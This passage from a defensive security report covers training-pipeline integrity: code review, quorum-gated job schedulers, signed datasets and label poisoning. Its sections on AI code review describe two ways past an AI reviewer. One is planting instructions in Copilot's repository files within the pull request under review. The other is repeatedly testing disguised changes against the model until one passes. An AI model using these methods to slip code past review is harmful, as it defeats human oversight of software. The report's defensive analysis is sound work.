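That person also has to notice the problem. In the "hypocrite commits" experiment, a researcher tried to introduce vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to see whether reviewers would spot them. The reviewers caught most but not all. Linux has unusually experienced reviewers, so a small team at a ministry should not expect to do better.

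The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, was slower. An account in the name of Jia Tan appeared in 2021 and began contributing useful changes. Another account complained about slow releases and pressed the sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, who replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that Tan would have a bigger role. Tan first published a release in March 2023. In February 2024 Tan added two test files containing a disguised backdoor, which shipped in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On affected machines, the holder of a particular key could run any command through ssh, a remote login program.

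The test files did nothing on their own. An engineer investigating odd behaviour in ssh reported on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2024) that the line that activated them was missing from the repository. The line appeared only in the release archives, which Tan had built and signed, according to Malka. Tan's signature was genuine, so checking it would not have exposed the added line.

If xz had required two-person review, Collin would have had to approve the test files. But he could not have read the compressed data, and the name of one file marked it as deliberately corrupt, which is normal for a compression project's test files. Build provenance could have caught the extra line in the archives, which no review of the repository could have found because the line was not there. If Linux distributors had accepted only archives that an official build service made from the public repository,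 they would have rejected Tan's. Tan would then have had to put the line in the repository, where other people might have read it.

Neither control solves the underlying problem that Tan had become trusted. If Tan had also controlled the second reviewer's account, or recruited its owner, the backdoor could have entered the source with two valid approvals. SLSA does not currently address collusion, harmful code disguised as harmless, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them. It suggests requiring more reviewers, or more senior ones, to make collusion harder, but warns of diminishing returns.

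### What the levels leave out

SLSA also doesn't cover code quality, so two people can approve a script with a serious bug and the result still meets Level 4. SLSA does not protect against a dishonest producer either. If a contractor's management decides to supply a sabotaged training program, it can tell two employees to approve the code, and all the records will be accurate. The ministry could require its own staff to review the source, but it would need the contractor's consent and reviewers with enough skill.

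The third exclusion probably matters most for machine learning. A program's level doesn't cover its dependencies, the outside libraries it uses, because otherwise everyone would have to start with the most distant supplier. A training script of a few hundred lines may load millions of lines of other people's code, some of which decodes the images and computes the changes to the weights. An attacker who alters the image decoder can affect what the model learns without touching the script. The ministry can list the hash of every library in its build and review each update, but it can't realistically read all the libraries' code.

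### When an agent writes the code

Level 4 assumes that a person wrote the change or at least understands it, which is often no longer true at the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In January, Fortune (2026) reported much lower shares at many other software companies.

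Suppose one of the ministry's engineers asks an AI agent to make the script load images faster. The agent edits the file on the engineer's laptop and submits the change from the engineer's account, so the repository records the engineer as the author. Once a colleague approves the change, it satisfies Level 4, even if the colleague is the only person who has read it.

If the agent has its own account, the engineer may be able to approve the agent's work as though a colleague had written it. SLSA treats this as a case of one person controlling two accounts. GitHub prevents this for Copilot, its own coding agent, by not counting an approval from the person who asked for the change, so someone else must approve it. In a repository that requires one approval, that other person may still be the only one who reads the code.

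OpenFab, a tool that TODO Group (2026) described in July, similarly prevents an agent from merging its own code until a chosen number of approvers agree. The agent generates the code from a plain-language request, and OpenFab records the approvals as evidence.

No repository setting can reliably detect code that an agent wrote and an engineer submitted as their own. The simplest remedy is for the ministry to require two approvals from people other than the submitter, so that at least two people are responsible for reading every change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. This takes more of the team's time, but it matches the ministry's existing rule for training jobs.

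### When an agent reviews it

SLSA's definition of a trusted person rules out an AI as one of the two reviewers. However, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's approval could count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. Copilot can also review changes written by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). An organisation that switches on approvals should therefore find out whether Copilot could both write and approve the same change.

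Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter rules for repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, including signed commits, additional reviews for some changes and designated teams for critical files. Claude would "augment" the review of routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and speed up the re-review of small updates to changes that were already approved. This would satisfy Level 4 if "augment" means that a person still approves the final revision with Claude's help. If Claude alone checks the update, the final revision lacks a second human's approval, and an attacker would want to hide something in a small, late update.

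In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) stated that its automated reviewer would not approve changes, which was "still a human call". By July, according to Cat Wu of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, Claude was increasingly reviewing changes to the product's outer layers by itself, while a human owner still reviewed every change to its core (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). The team started with human review of everything and, over more than six months, dropped the human reviewer for particular files once Claude was catching all the issues there. It also added changes that had caused incidents to a test set for the automated reviewer. These rules are for a product, and Anthropic may well apply stricter ones to the code that trains its models.

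The main argument for counting AI review as an approval is that people cannot keep up. Anthropic reported that its engineers' code output had grown 200% in a year and that many changes were only being skimmed. After it introduced the automated reviewer, the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. The reviewer also flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said they would have missed it. Approval from a person who skims twenty changes a day may be worth less than approval from a careful automated reviewer.

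Opponents worry that the review would not be independent. *The Unverified Developer* (2026), a talk at a Carnegie Mellon software-security event, argued that existing trust boundaries no longer hold when the same entity generates and reviews code. A model that fails to recognise a flaw while writing code may also miss it while reviewing. An attacker with access to the same model can also privately test hundreds of disguised versions until one passes, whereas a human colleague would become suspicious long before that.

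The evidence so far supports using AI as an additional reviewer more than as a replacement. Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. All of those bugs had already escaped the company's existing checks, so the result shows that Claude finds bugs people miss, but not how many bugs it would miss that people catch. The bugs were also presumably accidental, whereas the ministry has to worry about someone trying to fool the reviewer.

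A more specific weakness of Copilot is that someone proposing a change can edit Copilot's instructions in the same pull request. Teams can keep these instructions in the repository, for example to explain which odd-looking patterns are intentional. GitHub has Copilot read them from the branch under review so that engineers can test changes to them. An attacker could therefore add a note that skipping certain image labels is deliberate. This is hard to reconcile with SLSA's condition that no one person can influence a trusted robot, even if instructions do not strictly count as its code. Excluding the instruction files from those Copilot may approve should help.

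The argument about volume is weak for the ministry. Its training code is short and changes perhaps a few times a week, so two people have time to read it. The ministry should also run an AI reviewer on every change, ideally a different model from the one its engineers use to write code. The human reviewers should see the AI's comments, but the AI should not count as one of the two reviewers.

### The ministry's scripts, notebooks and settings

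To apply Level 4, the ministry would put all its training scripts in one repository and protect the main branch. Before each job, its five job approvers would check that the commit in the manifest has a valid review statement, so they would not have to reread the code. The scheduler would then repeat the check. The engineers who review code need to understand training, because the most damaging changes can look like routine cleanup. For example, a line that discards pictures smaller than 64 pixels across could remove most examples of distant artillery from the training data.

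Notebooks, which researchers like to use for experiments, are harder to control. A notebook is a document in which an engineer writes code in separate blocks, runs them one at a time and sees the results underneath. The file mixes code with charts and other output, so rerunning it can change hundreds of lines even if the code stays the same, and a reviewer may overlook an important code change among them.

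A saved notebook also may not match the code the engineer ran. Suppose the engineer runs a block that removes all pictures of launchers from the list of training images, then deletes the block. The shortened list stays in the computer's memory, and the next block trains on it. Two reviewers could read every line of the saved notebook without finding anything wrong. The ministry should therefore allow notebooks only for experiments whose weights can never be loaded onto a drone. When an experiment works, the engineer would rewrite it as a script, submit it for review and run it from a fresh container image.

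Settings can bypass code review when engineers keep them in a shared folder or type them in when they start a job. SLSA calls such values external parameters and gives the example of an attacker who builds approved code with an unapproved option that changes how the program behaves. At the ministry, reviewers might approve a script with an option to exclude one type of vehicle because it is useful for experiments. Someone could then use that option to exclude launchers from the September retraining, even though two people had reviewed every line of the code.

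The ministry could keep its settings files in the repository, under the same review rules as the scripts, and make the training program reject any value that doesn't come from those files. Spradlin and colleagues caution that not all configuration can be treated as code. The number of processors, for instance, may depend on what is free that day, and some scripts process more images at once when they have more processors, which changes how the model learns. Such values belong in the approval manifest, with an allowed range if the approvers can't know the exact figure in advance.

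## Schedulers that refuse unapproved training jobs

Two-person review gives the ministry reason to trust the reviewed training code, but an engineer with access to the cluster can still run unreviewed code. The cluster itself has to refuse any job that lacks the right approvals. Google has enforced a similar rule on its ordinary software for years, and its system is a good starting point, although Google exempts some machine-learning work from human review.

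### Binary Authorization for Borg

Borg runs Google's software on the company's clusters. It launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Binary Authorization for Borg, a check that Google explained in a document last updated in May 2024, controls which programs can run with access to sensitive data.

The process starts with code review. Google keeps most of its source code in one repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. Settings, including any command-line options used to start a job, go through the same review.

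A locked-down build system, isolated from the employees who use it, then turns the reviewed code into a program and signs provenance for it.

Every job on Borg runs under a service identity, which works like a user account for a program and determines what data the job can read. The team that owns the service writes a policy for that identity. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the container to readable source code, and that both the code and the settings came from the official repository. Changing the policy is a code change, so it needs a review too.

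When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the job passes, the controller gives it a certificate to prove its identity to databases and other services. If the job fails, Borg doesn't start it, even if the submitter has permission to launch jobs. Another process rechecks running jobs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any that no longer meet the policy.

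The certificate is the part most worth copying. A program that an engineer starts by hand on one of the machines has no certificate, so the databases won't give it any data.

However, Binary Authorization does not require a quorum for each launch. Two engineers approve the code once, and then a single authorised employee can launch it repeatedly. Nobody could individually approve 4 billion launches a week. This suits a web service, which does much the same thing each time it starts. But the same training script produces different models from different data, so the ministry's approvers need to approve each job as well as the code.

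### Google's exception for machine learning

Google states that human code review before deployment is not well suited to a few kinds of work, such as the iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis. It uses alternative controls in these cases but does not describe them. Development jobs without access to sensitive data can also run with fewer controls.

A researcher working on recognising camouflaged trucks might change one line of code, train for ten minutes, check the errors and repeat this twenty times a day. If each run had to wait an hour for a colleague's approval, the researcher would complete only a few. Most of the colleague's reviewing would also be wasted, because most of the code would be discarded by the evening.

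The exception counts against requiring a quorum for every training job, because Google has long experience with enforced approvals and still decided against human review here. But it gives the ministry little reason to exempt its regular retraining, which runs a stable script on new images every few weeks. It is also unclear from Google's wording whether the exception covers the final training run for one of its own products.

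### What the approvers sign

For each retraining job, the submitter fills in an approval manifest. The ministry's might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
serial:            2026-0117
purpose:           December retraining, vehicle model
submitter:         engineer-14
code_commit:       9b41...e07c
container:         sha256:52fd...a913
settings:          sha256:c08e...417b
dataset:           sha256:e7a2...90d4
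starting_weights:  sha256:1f66...bb28
processors:        8 to 16
max_hours:         30
start_before:      2026-12-12 18:00 UTC
max_restarts:      3
write_to:          candidates/2026-0117
network_access:    none
```

The approvers' signatures go in a separate file because adding them to the manifest would change its hash. The signing software should also put the manifest into a standard form before hashing it. Otherwise, a program that reorders its lines would invalidate every signature.

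The rules for how many approvals a job needs and whose signatures count belong in the enforcement point's own configuration, which the ministry protects separately, and not in the manifest. If the manifest set these rules, a submitter could write "approvals: 1".

The scheduler picks the exact number of processors from the signed range. *Execution Envelopes* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a standard internal record for requests to run AI work. Nobody may rewrite the original request, and the system adds the resources it granted separately afterwards. The ministry should do the same, so if the scheduler assigns 12 processors, it should record that number next to the signed manifest and leave the manifest unchanged. Tallam's record is purely descriptive, and he warns against treating it as permission to run anything.

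### The check on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system that many organisations use to run containers on clusters. People and programs create, change and delete jobs by sending requests to its API server. The ministry can register a validating webhook, which is its own program for accepting or rejecting these requests. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, validating webhooks run after any webhooks that modify the request. The ministry's program therefore checks the final version of the job, including any option that another component has added.

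The webhook fetches the manifest and its signatures, then checks that:

- at least three of the five approvers signed this exact manifest, and the submitter is not one of them
- the deadline has not passed, and nobody has used the serial number before
- the job's container, settings, inputs and resources match the manifest
- the commit has a record of two-person review, and the container has provenance linking it to that commit

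If any check fails, Kubernetes rejects the job.

The ministry has to choose carefully which requests reach the webhook. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that the server forwards only requests that match the operator's criteria. Kubernetes runs jobs as smaller units called pods, so if the criteria cover jobs but not pods, an engineer can avoid the check by creating a pod directly.

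A webhook has to respond within seconds, so the approvers must sign before anyone submits the job. Kueue, an add-on that manages job queues, can wait longer. An outside program marks each of a job's *Admission Checks* as pending, ready, rejected or due for a retry, and Kueue admits the job only when all of them are ready. The ministry could write a program that marks a check ready after counting three valid signatures.

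This has two drawbacks. Kueue reserves a job's share of the cluster before it runs the checks, so a job that waits two days for a signature could keep other jobs off those processors the whole time. The outside program can avoid this by requesting a retry, which releases the reservation. Kueue can also currently admit a job without waiting for a queue-wide check if it has not assigned the job a type of hardware. The ministry would do better to collect signatures first and use the webhook to block unapproved jobs. If it also wants the queue, it can add Kueue's check as an extra one.

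If the webhook crashes, Kubernetes can either reject every job the webhook should have checked or let them all through. Kubernetes (2022) lists rejecting them, known as failing closed, as a security practice with a trade-off that depends on the operator's threats. The ministry can tolerate a few hours without training much more easily than a few hours without approval checks. If jobs went through unchecked whenever the webhook crashed, an attacker could run an unapproved job just by crashing it.

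An administrator could also remove the webhook. Anyone with the right permissions can delete an ordinary admission policy (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes 1.36 introduced an experimental alternative, in which the API server loads policies from files on its disk before it accepts any requests. Nobody can change these policies through the API, and they can protect the ordinary policies as well (Kubernetes, *KEP-5793*). Someone who can edit the server's disk can still change the policy files, but the ministry can give that access to far fewer people.

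### The check on Slurm

Slurm, a scheduler used on many supercomputers, has a comparable hook, a job-submit plugin that runs when someone submits or modifies a job and can reject it. The ministry can repeat the check in a prolog, a script that Slurm runs on the assigned machines before the job starts.

Slurm users often submit a script that can contain any commands, which makes the job hard to compare with a manifest. The ministry should therefore accept only one fixed launch command, which takes a manifest's serial number and starts the container listed there. It should also block remote logins to the training machines. A common Slurm setup allows logins only from people who have a job on the machine, so an engineer with an approved job could wait for it to start and then log in to the same machine.

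Kubernetes has the same problem, because engineers with the right permission can open a command line inside a running container. From there, they could stop the approved script and run their own with the job's access to the images. The ministry has to remove that permission on its production cluster, even though engineers find it very useful for debugging.

### A credential for data and checkpoints

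Besides passing the admission check, the job should need a credential that it can get only after approval, as on Borg.

At the ministry, a credential service would check the manifest and signatures again, independently of the webhook. It would then issue a credential that lets the job read one dataset and one set of starting weights, and write checkpoints to one folder. The storage systems would refuse all other requests from the training cluster. An attacker who disabled the webhook could start a job, but the job couldn't read the training images or save its weights.

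The credential might last an hour, and the service would renew it while the job runs. If the approvers find a problem during the run, they can tell the service to stop renewing it, and the job loses its access within an hour.

A thief could still copy a credential and use it from another machine during that hour. In the prototype from Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, a stolen credential is useless without its private key, which must sign every request. The signature covers the time, the type of request and a number that changes each time, so a recorded request doesn't work twice. At the ministry, each job could generate its own key when it starts, and the key would disappear when the job ends.

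None of this works if engineers can read the production images from their own accounts, because one of them could copy the archive to a workstation and train a model there without approval. The release check would then have to catch the unapproved weights.

### Late starts, repeats and restarts

An approval should expire because the facts behind it change. Three people approved the dataset on Monday, but the ministry might learn on Wednesday that some of the new labels are wrong. The manifest therefore has a deadline for starting and a separate limit on running time. If one deadline covered both, a 30-hour job that started an hour before the deadline would lose its credential after one hour.

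To limit each serial number to one job, the credential service has to look up the number and mark it as used in a single step. If these are separate steps, two copies of a job submitted at the same instant could both pass the lookup before the number is marked as used.

Restarts complicate this rule. Long training jobs crash often, usually because of faulty hardware, and waking three approvers at night to resume one is impractical. The sample manifest allows three restarts under the same serial number. But a restarted job begins from its latest checkpoint, which did not exist when the approvers signed, so they could not have signed its hash.

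An attacker could crash a job and replace its checkpoint before it resumes. To prevent this, the storage system should record the hash of each checkpoint as the job writes it. The credential service would then allow a restart only from an unchanged checkpoint that the same job wrote. It should also carry over the hours already used, or three restarts would let a job with a 30-hour limit run for 120 hours.

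### Files that change after approval

If the webhook checks the dataset's hash at noon and the job starts reading images at 12:10, anyone who can write to the archive has ten minutes to swap some of them. The model would then train on different images even though the check was accurate.

The simplest remedy is to copy the approved inputs to storage where nobody can alter them, and have the job request each file by its hash instead of its name. The loading software can then rehash each file as it reads it. Containers need the same treatment, because somebody can move a label such as "trainer:latest" to a different container.

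The job can also change itself, because many training scripts download libraries or pretrained models when they start. Whoever controls those downloads controls part of the training. The sample manifest therefore allows network access only to the ministry's own storage. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes a gate that checks signatures and provenance before files enter training, similarly recommends restricting network traffic and giving jobs as few permissions as possible.

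### Products that offer quorum approval

Several commercial products can require more than one person to approve an action. Paid versions of GitLab, a code-hosting service, can hold a deployment until a set number of people approve it. The enterprise version of HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys, can withhold a secret until enough people authorise its release. The ministry could build its credential service on this Vault feature, but it would still have to write the software that compares the job with the manifest.

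Google sells a version of Binary Authorization to its cloud customers. Lees and Chuvakin describe a policy under which a container runs only if it came from the central build system, passed a vulnerability scan and was signed by a quality-assurance engineer. If a policy names three signers, which Google calls attestors, all three must sign, so a policy cannot directly express "any three of these five". Binary Authorization also checks the container but not the data, so an approved training program could still run on an unapproved dataset.

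The schedulers provide hooks for adding approval checks but have no built-in quorum rule. Kueue has built-in checks for obtaining machines and for sending jobs to other clusters, and users must write plugins for any others. No widely used product appears to require a quorum to approve a training job's code, settings, data and starting weights together.

Fenoglio and Treleaven's prototype comes closest to a scheduler that refuses unapproved training jobs. They designed it for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A quorum of organisations has to agree before a training session can be created. Administrators then issue signed, expiring credentials that list what each participant may do, such as fetch the current model or submit an update. A gateway checks every request, including requests to retrieve a checkpoint.

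They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the gateway refused requests that a credential did not cover or that were signed with the wrong key. But the gateway checks only the credential, which one organisation signs. The prototype relies on an administrative process to obtain the quorum beforehand, so an attacker who got round that process would face no further check that the organisations had agreed. The prototype also cannot revoke a credential during a session. The design is useful for the ministry's credential service, but the ministry would have to add a way to count approvals.

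### 333 hours a week

A gate uses negligible computing time. In Fenoglio and Treleaven's test, a full check took a median of 0.261 milliseconds on an otherwise idle machine. At that speed, checking 2,000 jobs takes about half a second.

People are much slower. Suppose a research organisation starts 2,000 training jobs a week, and two approvers spend five minutes on each. That comes to

2,000 × 2 × 5 = 20,000 minutes

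or about 333 hours a week, which is more than eight people working full time. Each of them would approve 96 jobs a day. It is hard to believe that anyone would still be reading the manifests properly by Thursday, so the organisation would be paying eight salaries for signatures that mean very little. It would also pay for the researchers' waiting time, which could easily exceed the signing time.

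Approving the ministry's own retraining takes little time by comparison. If three approvers each spend a full hour on one job every three weeks, their combined work averages one hour a week. The time becomes a problem only if the ministry applies the same rule to its researchers' experiments.

There are three obvious ways to reduce it. The hours below are based on invented but plausible numbers for the same organisation, with two approvers each time.

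| What people approve | Assumed weekly load | Approvers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Every job | 2,000 jobs, 5 minutes each | 333 hours |
| Templates, plus jobs that fit none | 20 templates at 30 minutes, 100 jobs at 5 minutes | 37 hours |
| Only large runs | 40 jobs, 30 minutes each | 40 hours |
| Only runs whose weights can leave research | 10 jobs, 60 minutes each | 20 hours |

### Approving a template

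A template is a manifest with blanks. The approvers lock the code, container and dataset, and set limits on everything else, such as a range of learning rates. Researchers can then start as many jobs as they like within those limits, and the webhook checks the values automatically. This resembles Google's arrangement, in which people review something once and a machine enforces it at each launch.

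Choosing limits that are safe in every combination is hard. A range of minimum image sizes, for instance, could still let somebody discard the images of distant artillery.

Unlimited repetition is also a risk. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. Someone could run an approved template 500 times and submit the model that is worst at recognising launchers. The template should therefore limit the number of runs, and the approvers should separately sign each job meant to produce a model for the drones.

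### Gating only large runs

A threshold based on computing time is easy to enforce, because the scheduler already has the number of processors and the running time requested for each job. It makes sense for a laboratory that worries mainly about wasting money, or about training a far more capable model without anyone's agreement.

Requiring approval only for jobs above a computing-time threshold is a poor defence against sabotage. Fine-tuning an existing model to label one type of launcher as a truck might take a single processor less than an hour, which would fall below any sensible threshold. Someone could also split a large run into twenty small ones, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint. The scheduler can prevent this by adding up the computing time used to produce each set of starting weights, but only if it has a reliable record of where the weights came from.

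### Gating only runs whose weights can leave

The third approach lets researchers train whatever they like in an area from which no weights can reach the drones. Only jobs in a separate production area need a quorum. A bad experiment, whatever its size, then harms nobody outside the research team.

This is the best fit for the ministry because the approvers spend their effort on the few models that soldiers will rely on. Production jobs must reject starting weights from the research area, or an approved model could be trained from an unapproved one. When an experiment succeeds, the researcher submits the code and settings for review, and the ministry trains the model again in production. That might take another 30 hours of computing, but it is much easier than trying to work out from the research weights whether somebody tampered with them.

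The approach does little to prevent theft, because researchers still handle real images and working models. The ministry needs other controls to stop them from taking copies.

### The SL5 Standard's two zones

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an AI laboratory would have to build to reach Security Level 5. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defined that level as protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Version 0.1 of the standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, which wants laboratories to have the option of reaching Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

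The whole network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, areas called Weight Enclaves hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including training and fine-tuning systems. Only authorised software can run in an enclave, and developers must test and sign all code before it goes in. The standard bans interactive coding environments there, which rules out notebooks.

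The standard also requires the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the training, to check that code is signed before running it. That way, an attacker who took over the scheduler still could not run unsigned code on them. Signed operations can leak the weights if an attacker runs them in a particular sequence, so the standard also calls for laboratories to prevent this. Current chips do not meet all of these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, code verification relies on a protected mode of the main processor, whereas the standard calls for the accelerator to be secure even if the rest of the machine is not.

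Elsewhere on the network, laboratories may run code that has not passed full human review. Thiergart and colleagues intend this mainly for automated research, in which AI models write and run experiments. These experiments run on confined machines with limited privileges. Like Google's exception, this one is based on the judgement that reviewing every experiment would make research too slow, but the standard specifies where the unreviewed code may run.

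A signature on the code does not necessarily show that a quorum approved it. The standard calls for dual authorization of critical operations involving the protected models, and at least one of the people approving an operation on weights must hold the highest of its five clearance levels. It suggests enforcing dual authorization with split keys or approval software. But like the NIST control it is based on, the standard lets each laboratory choose which operations need two people, so a laboratory could exempt the start of training jobs.

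The ministry could adopt the ban on interactive coding and the requirement for signed code almost unchanged. The standard's main defence against theft would help the ministry less. It limits how fast data can physically leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long. Thiergart and colleagues note that this limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A model that recognises vehicles may fit on a memory stick, and the ministry has to send it to the drones every few weeks anyway.

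## Signed and versioned datasets

The ministry's approval manifest has one line for the dataset, and the hash on that line must cover every image and label. The training job must also be able to check each image quickly, and the approvers need to see what has changed since the last retraining.

### One hash for a million images

Suppose the archive has grown from 400,000 images to 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰ and keeps the arithmetic simple. The ministry could pack all the images into one file and hash it, but then anyone checking a single image would have to read the whole archive.

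A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1979, avoids this. For each image, software writes a short record containing the image's number, its label and the hash of the image file, and then hashes the record. It then hashes these hashes together in pairs, which leaves half as many, and repeats the process. After 20 rounds one hash remains, called the root, which the approvers sign.

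With four images, the record hashes might be A, B, C and D. The software hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and then AB and CD to get the root. To prove that the third image belongs to the dataset, the prover supplies D and AB. The checker hashes the image's record to get C, hashes C and D together to get CD, then hashes AB and CD together and compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs two supplied hashes for four images and one more each time the archive doubles. For an image in the ministry's archive of a million, it needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

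Changing one label from "launcher" to "truck" changes the hash of that record and the 20 hashes above it, including the root, so the approvers' signatures no longer match.

A proof also reveals nothing readable about the other images, so the ministry could show an inspector that one picture was in the archive without handing over the rest. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses Merkle trees this way, to commit to a whole dataset without publishing its documents.

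The tree protects only what goes into the records. If the labels are in a file outside the tree, anyone can edit them without changing the root. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for signing photos and video, warns that attackers can also tamper with how a dataset is divided into training and test images and with the order in which the model receives them. Each record should therefore include whether its image is for training or testing, and the approved settings should fix the random seed that determines the order.

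Signing training data is an old proposal for this field. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes and England (2021) adapted a system for authenticating media files to cover datasets, software and models. The paper appeared at a military communications conference, and C2PA's guidance builds on it.

### Versions and signed changes

Three people can't look at a million images, but most images stay the same from one retraining to the next, so the approvers can review just the changes. Suppose the December version adds 6,200 images, removes 140 and relabels 310. The archive officer's software lists these changes in a file along with the old and new roots, and the officer signs the file. Each approver's software applies the changes to the old version and recalculates the root. If the result differs from the new root in the file, the list is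 wrong or incomplete, so an attacker can't hide a relabelled image by leaving it off the list.

The approvers can now spend their time on the changes. Software could group the relabelled images by old and new label, and a line reading "launcher to truck: 48" would be hard to miss. New images are more difficult because they have no earlier label to compare. If 48 of the 6,200 have wrong labels and an approver looks at 300 chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 48 is

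1 − (1 − 300/6,200)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.91

If the approver chose the 300 images from the whole archive instead, the chance would be about 1.4%. Both figures assume that the approver recognises a wrong label on sight, which is optimistic for blurred images of objects under camouflage nets. The approver's own software should make the random selection, since whoever submitted the images might pick 300 with correct labels.

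Each file of changes contains the previous root, so the files form a chain back to the first version. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a design for public logs of website certificates, uses Merkle trees to prove that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. The ministry can't apply this directly to its images because it sometimes has to remove some. But it can keep the files of changes in such a log, where a removal is another entry. An investigator could then rebuild any past version whose images the ministry still has.

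### The May 2025 guidance

Official advice recommends much of this. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defence contractors and the owners of national security systems to review it.

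Under the guidance, organisations should sign the original data, and whoever later changes the data should sign the change. The signatures should be ones that quantum computers can't forge, and they should cover data for fine-tuning and other later stages as well as for initial training. Where feasible, a signed database should keep every change permanently. If someone crops or resizes a picture for lasting use, the new version goes in as a separate entry with a note of what changed. Organisations should check the database's certificate for each training run and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database.

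One signature per change is enough under this guidance. NSA aims to stop any single party from altering the data undetected. This is a weaker aim than dual control, because the change may be detected only after a model has trained on the data. Under the ministry's rule, the archive officer's signature records who made the changes, but no job can read the new version until three approvers have signed its root.

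### A loader that stops

The loader is the part of the training program that feeds images to the model. Before training starts, it rebuilds the tree from the records and checks the root against the approved manifest. It then rehashes each image as it reads it and compares the result with its record.

When a picture fails the check, the loader should stop rather than skip it. Skipping would keep one damaged file in a million from ruining a 30-hour job, but it would also let an attacker remove every launcher from the training data by damaging the pictures that show one. To keep faulty disks from causing constant interruptions, the loader can first try to fetch the picture from a second copy of the archive. The replacement can come from any source, provided the hash matches.

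The loader's code needs two-person review. Proving afterwards that a run used this loader and this data is a separate problem.

Ordinary hardware can rehash a million pictures for every job. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a conventional processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash a language model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate, one processor core would need about an hour and 45 minutes to hash a million pictures of 2 megabytes each. Sixteen cores would finish in under seven minutes if the storage could keep up. The job would repeat this on every pass through the data, but hashing would still take a small part of 30 hours.

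Larger organisations may want a faster method. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing onto the graphics processors that do the training. For datasets, they also replaced the tree with a sum of hashes. If three images have the hashes 12, 7 and 30, the dataset's total is 49. Replacing the second image with one whose hash is 15 changes the total to 57, and the other images don't need rehashing. The real numbers are much longer, and the sum discards any overflow. The order of addition doesn't matter, which suits training because loaders usually shuffle the data.

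Their pipeline for loading, checking and preparing data ran up to 27 times faster than a conventional one on images and up to 10 times faster on text. With images loaded 32 at a time, checking took 13% of the pipeline's running time, against 41% on the conventional processor. But they tested only 50,000 images, each 32 pixels across, and 40,000 pieces of text, so the gains could be quite different for millions of large photographs.

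Sentry can compare the sum with the signature only after the model has processed the whole dataset, so the ministry would discover a swapped picture after training on it and would have to discard the weights. Sums are also easier to forge than ordinary hashes of the same length, because an attacker who alters many images can look for alterations that cancel out. Sentry's sum is 64 bytes long, which looks too short to resist a hostile state. The ministry should use the tree instead, because its archive is small enough.

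### 48 relabelled trucks

A few wrong labels can make a model fail on one class without lowering its overall accuracy. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to identify vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Roughly 84% were of cars and fewer than 3% were of trucks. Dahme then relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars and trained the network again. Averaged over three runs, the new model mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test for cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before.

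Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect errors on trucks because trucks are so rare. If a class makes up 3% of the test, getting every example of it wrong lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points, and scores can vary by that much between runs. The ministry's archive probably has the same imbalance, with far more ordinary trucks than launchers.

The attack was heavier than 0.5% suggests. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so Dahme had relabelled about a quarter of them, and a class with thousands of examples might be less affected. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Dahme reports a test with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the data contained. Overall accuracy also didn't fall when the model misclassified nearly every truck, which is odd unless the original model was already confusing many of them with buses or trams. However, the limit on how much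 a rare class can lower overall accuracy follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment.

As a defence, Dahme proposes that every stage of the pipeline sign its output before the next stage uses it. Once the recordings are ready for training, software builds a Merkle tree in which each record covers a recording's identifier, its label, the sound file and the processed version the network will receive. The training program checks the root before loading anything and aborts if it doesn't match. The signatures use ML-DSA because an attacker could otherwise save today's signed records and forge new ones once a large enough quantum computer exists.

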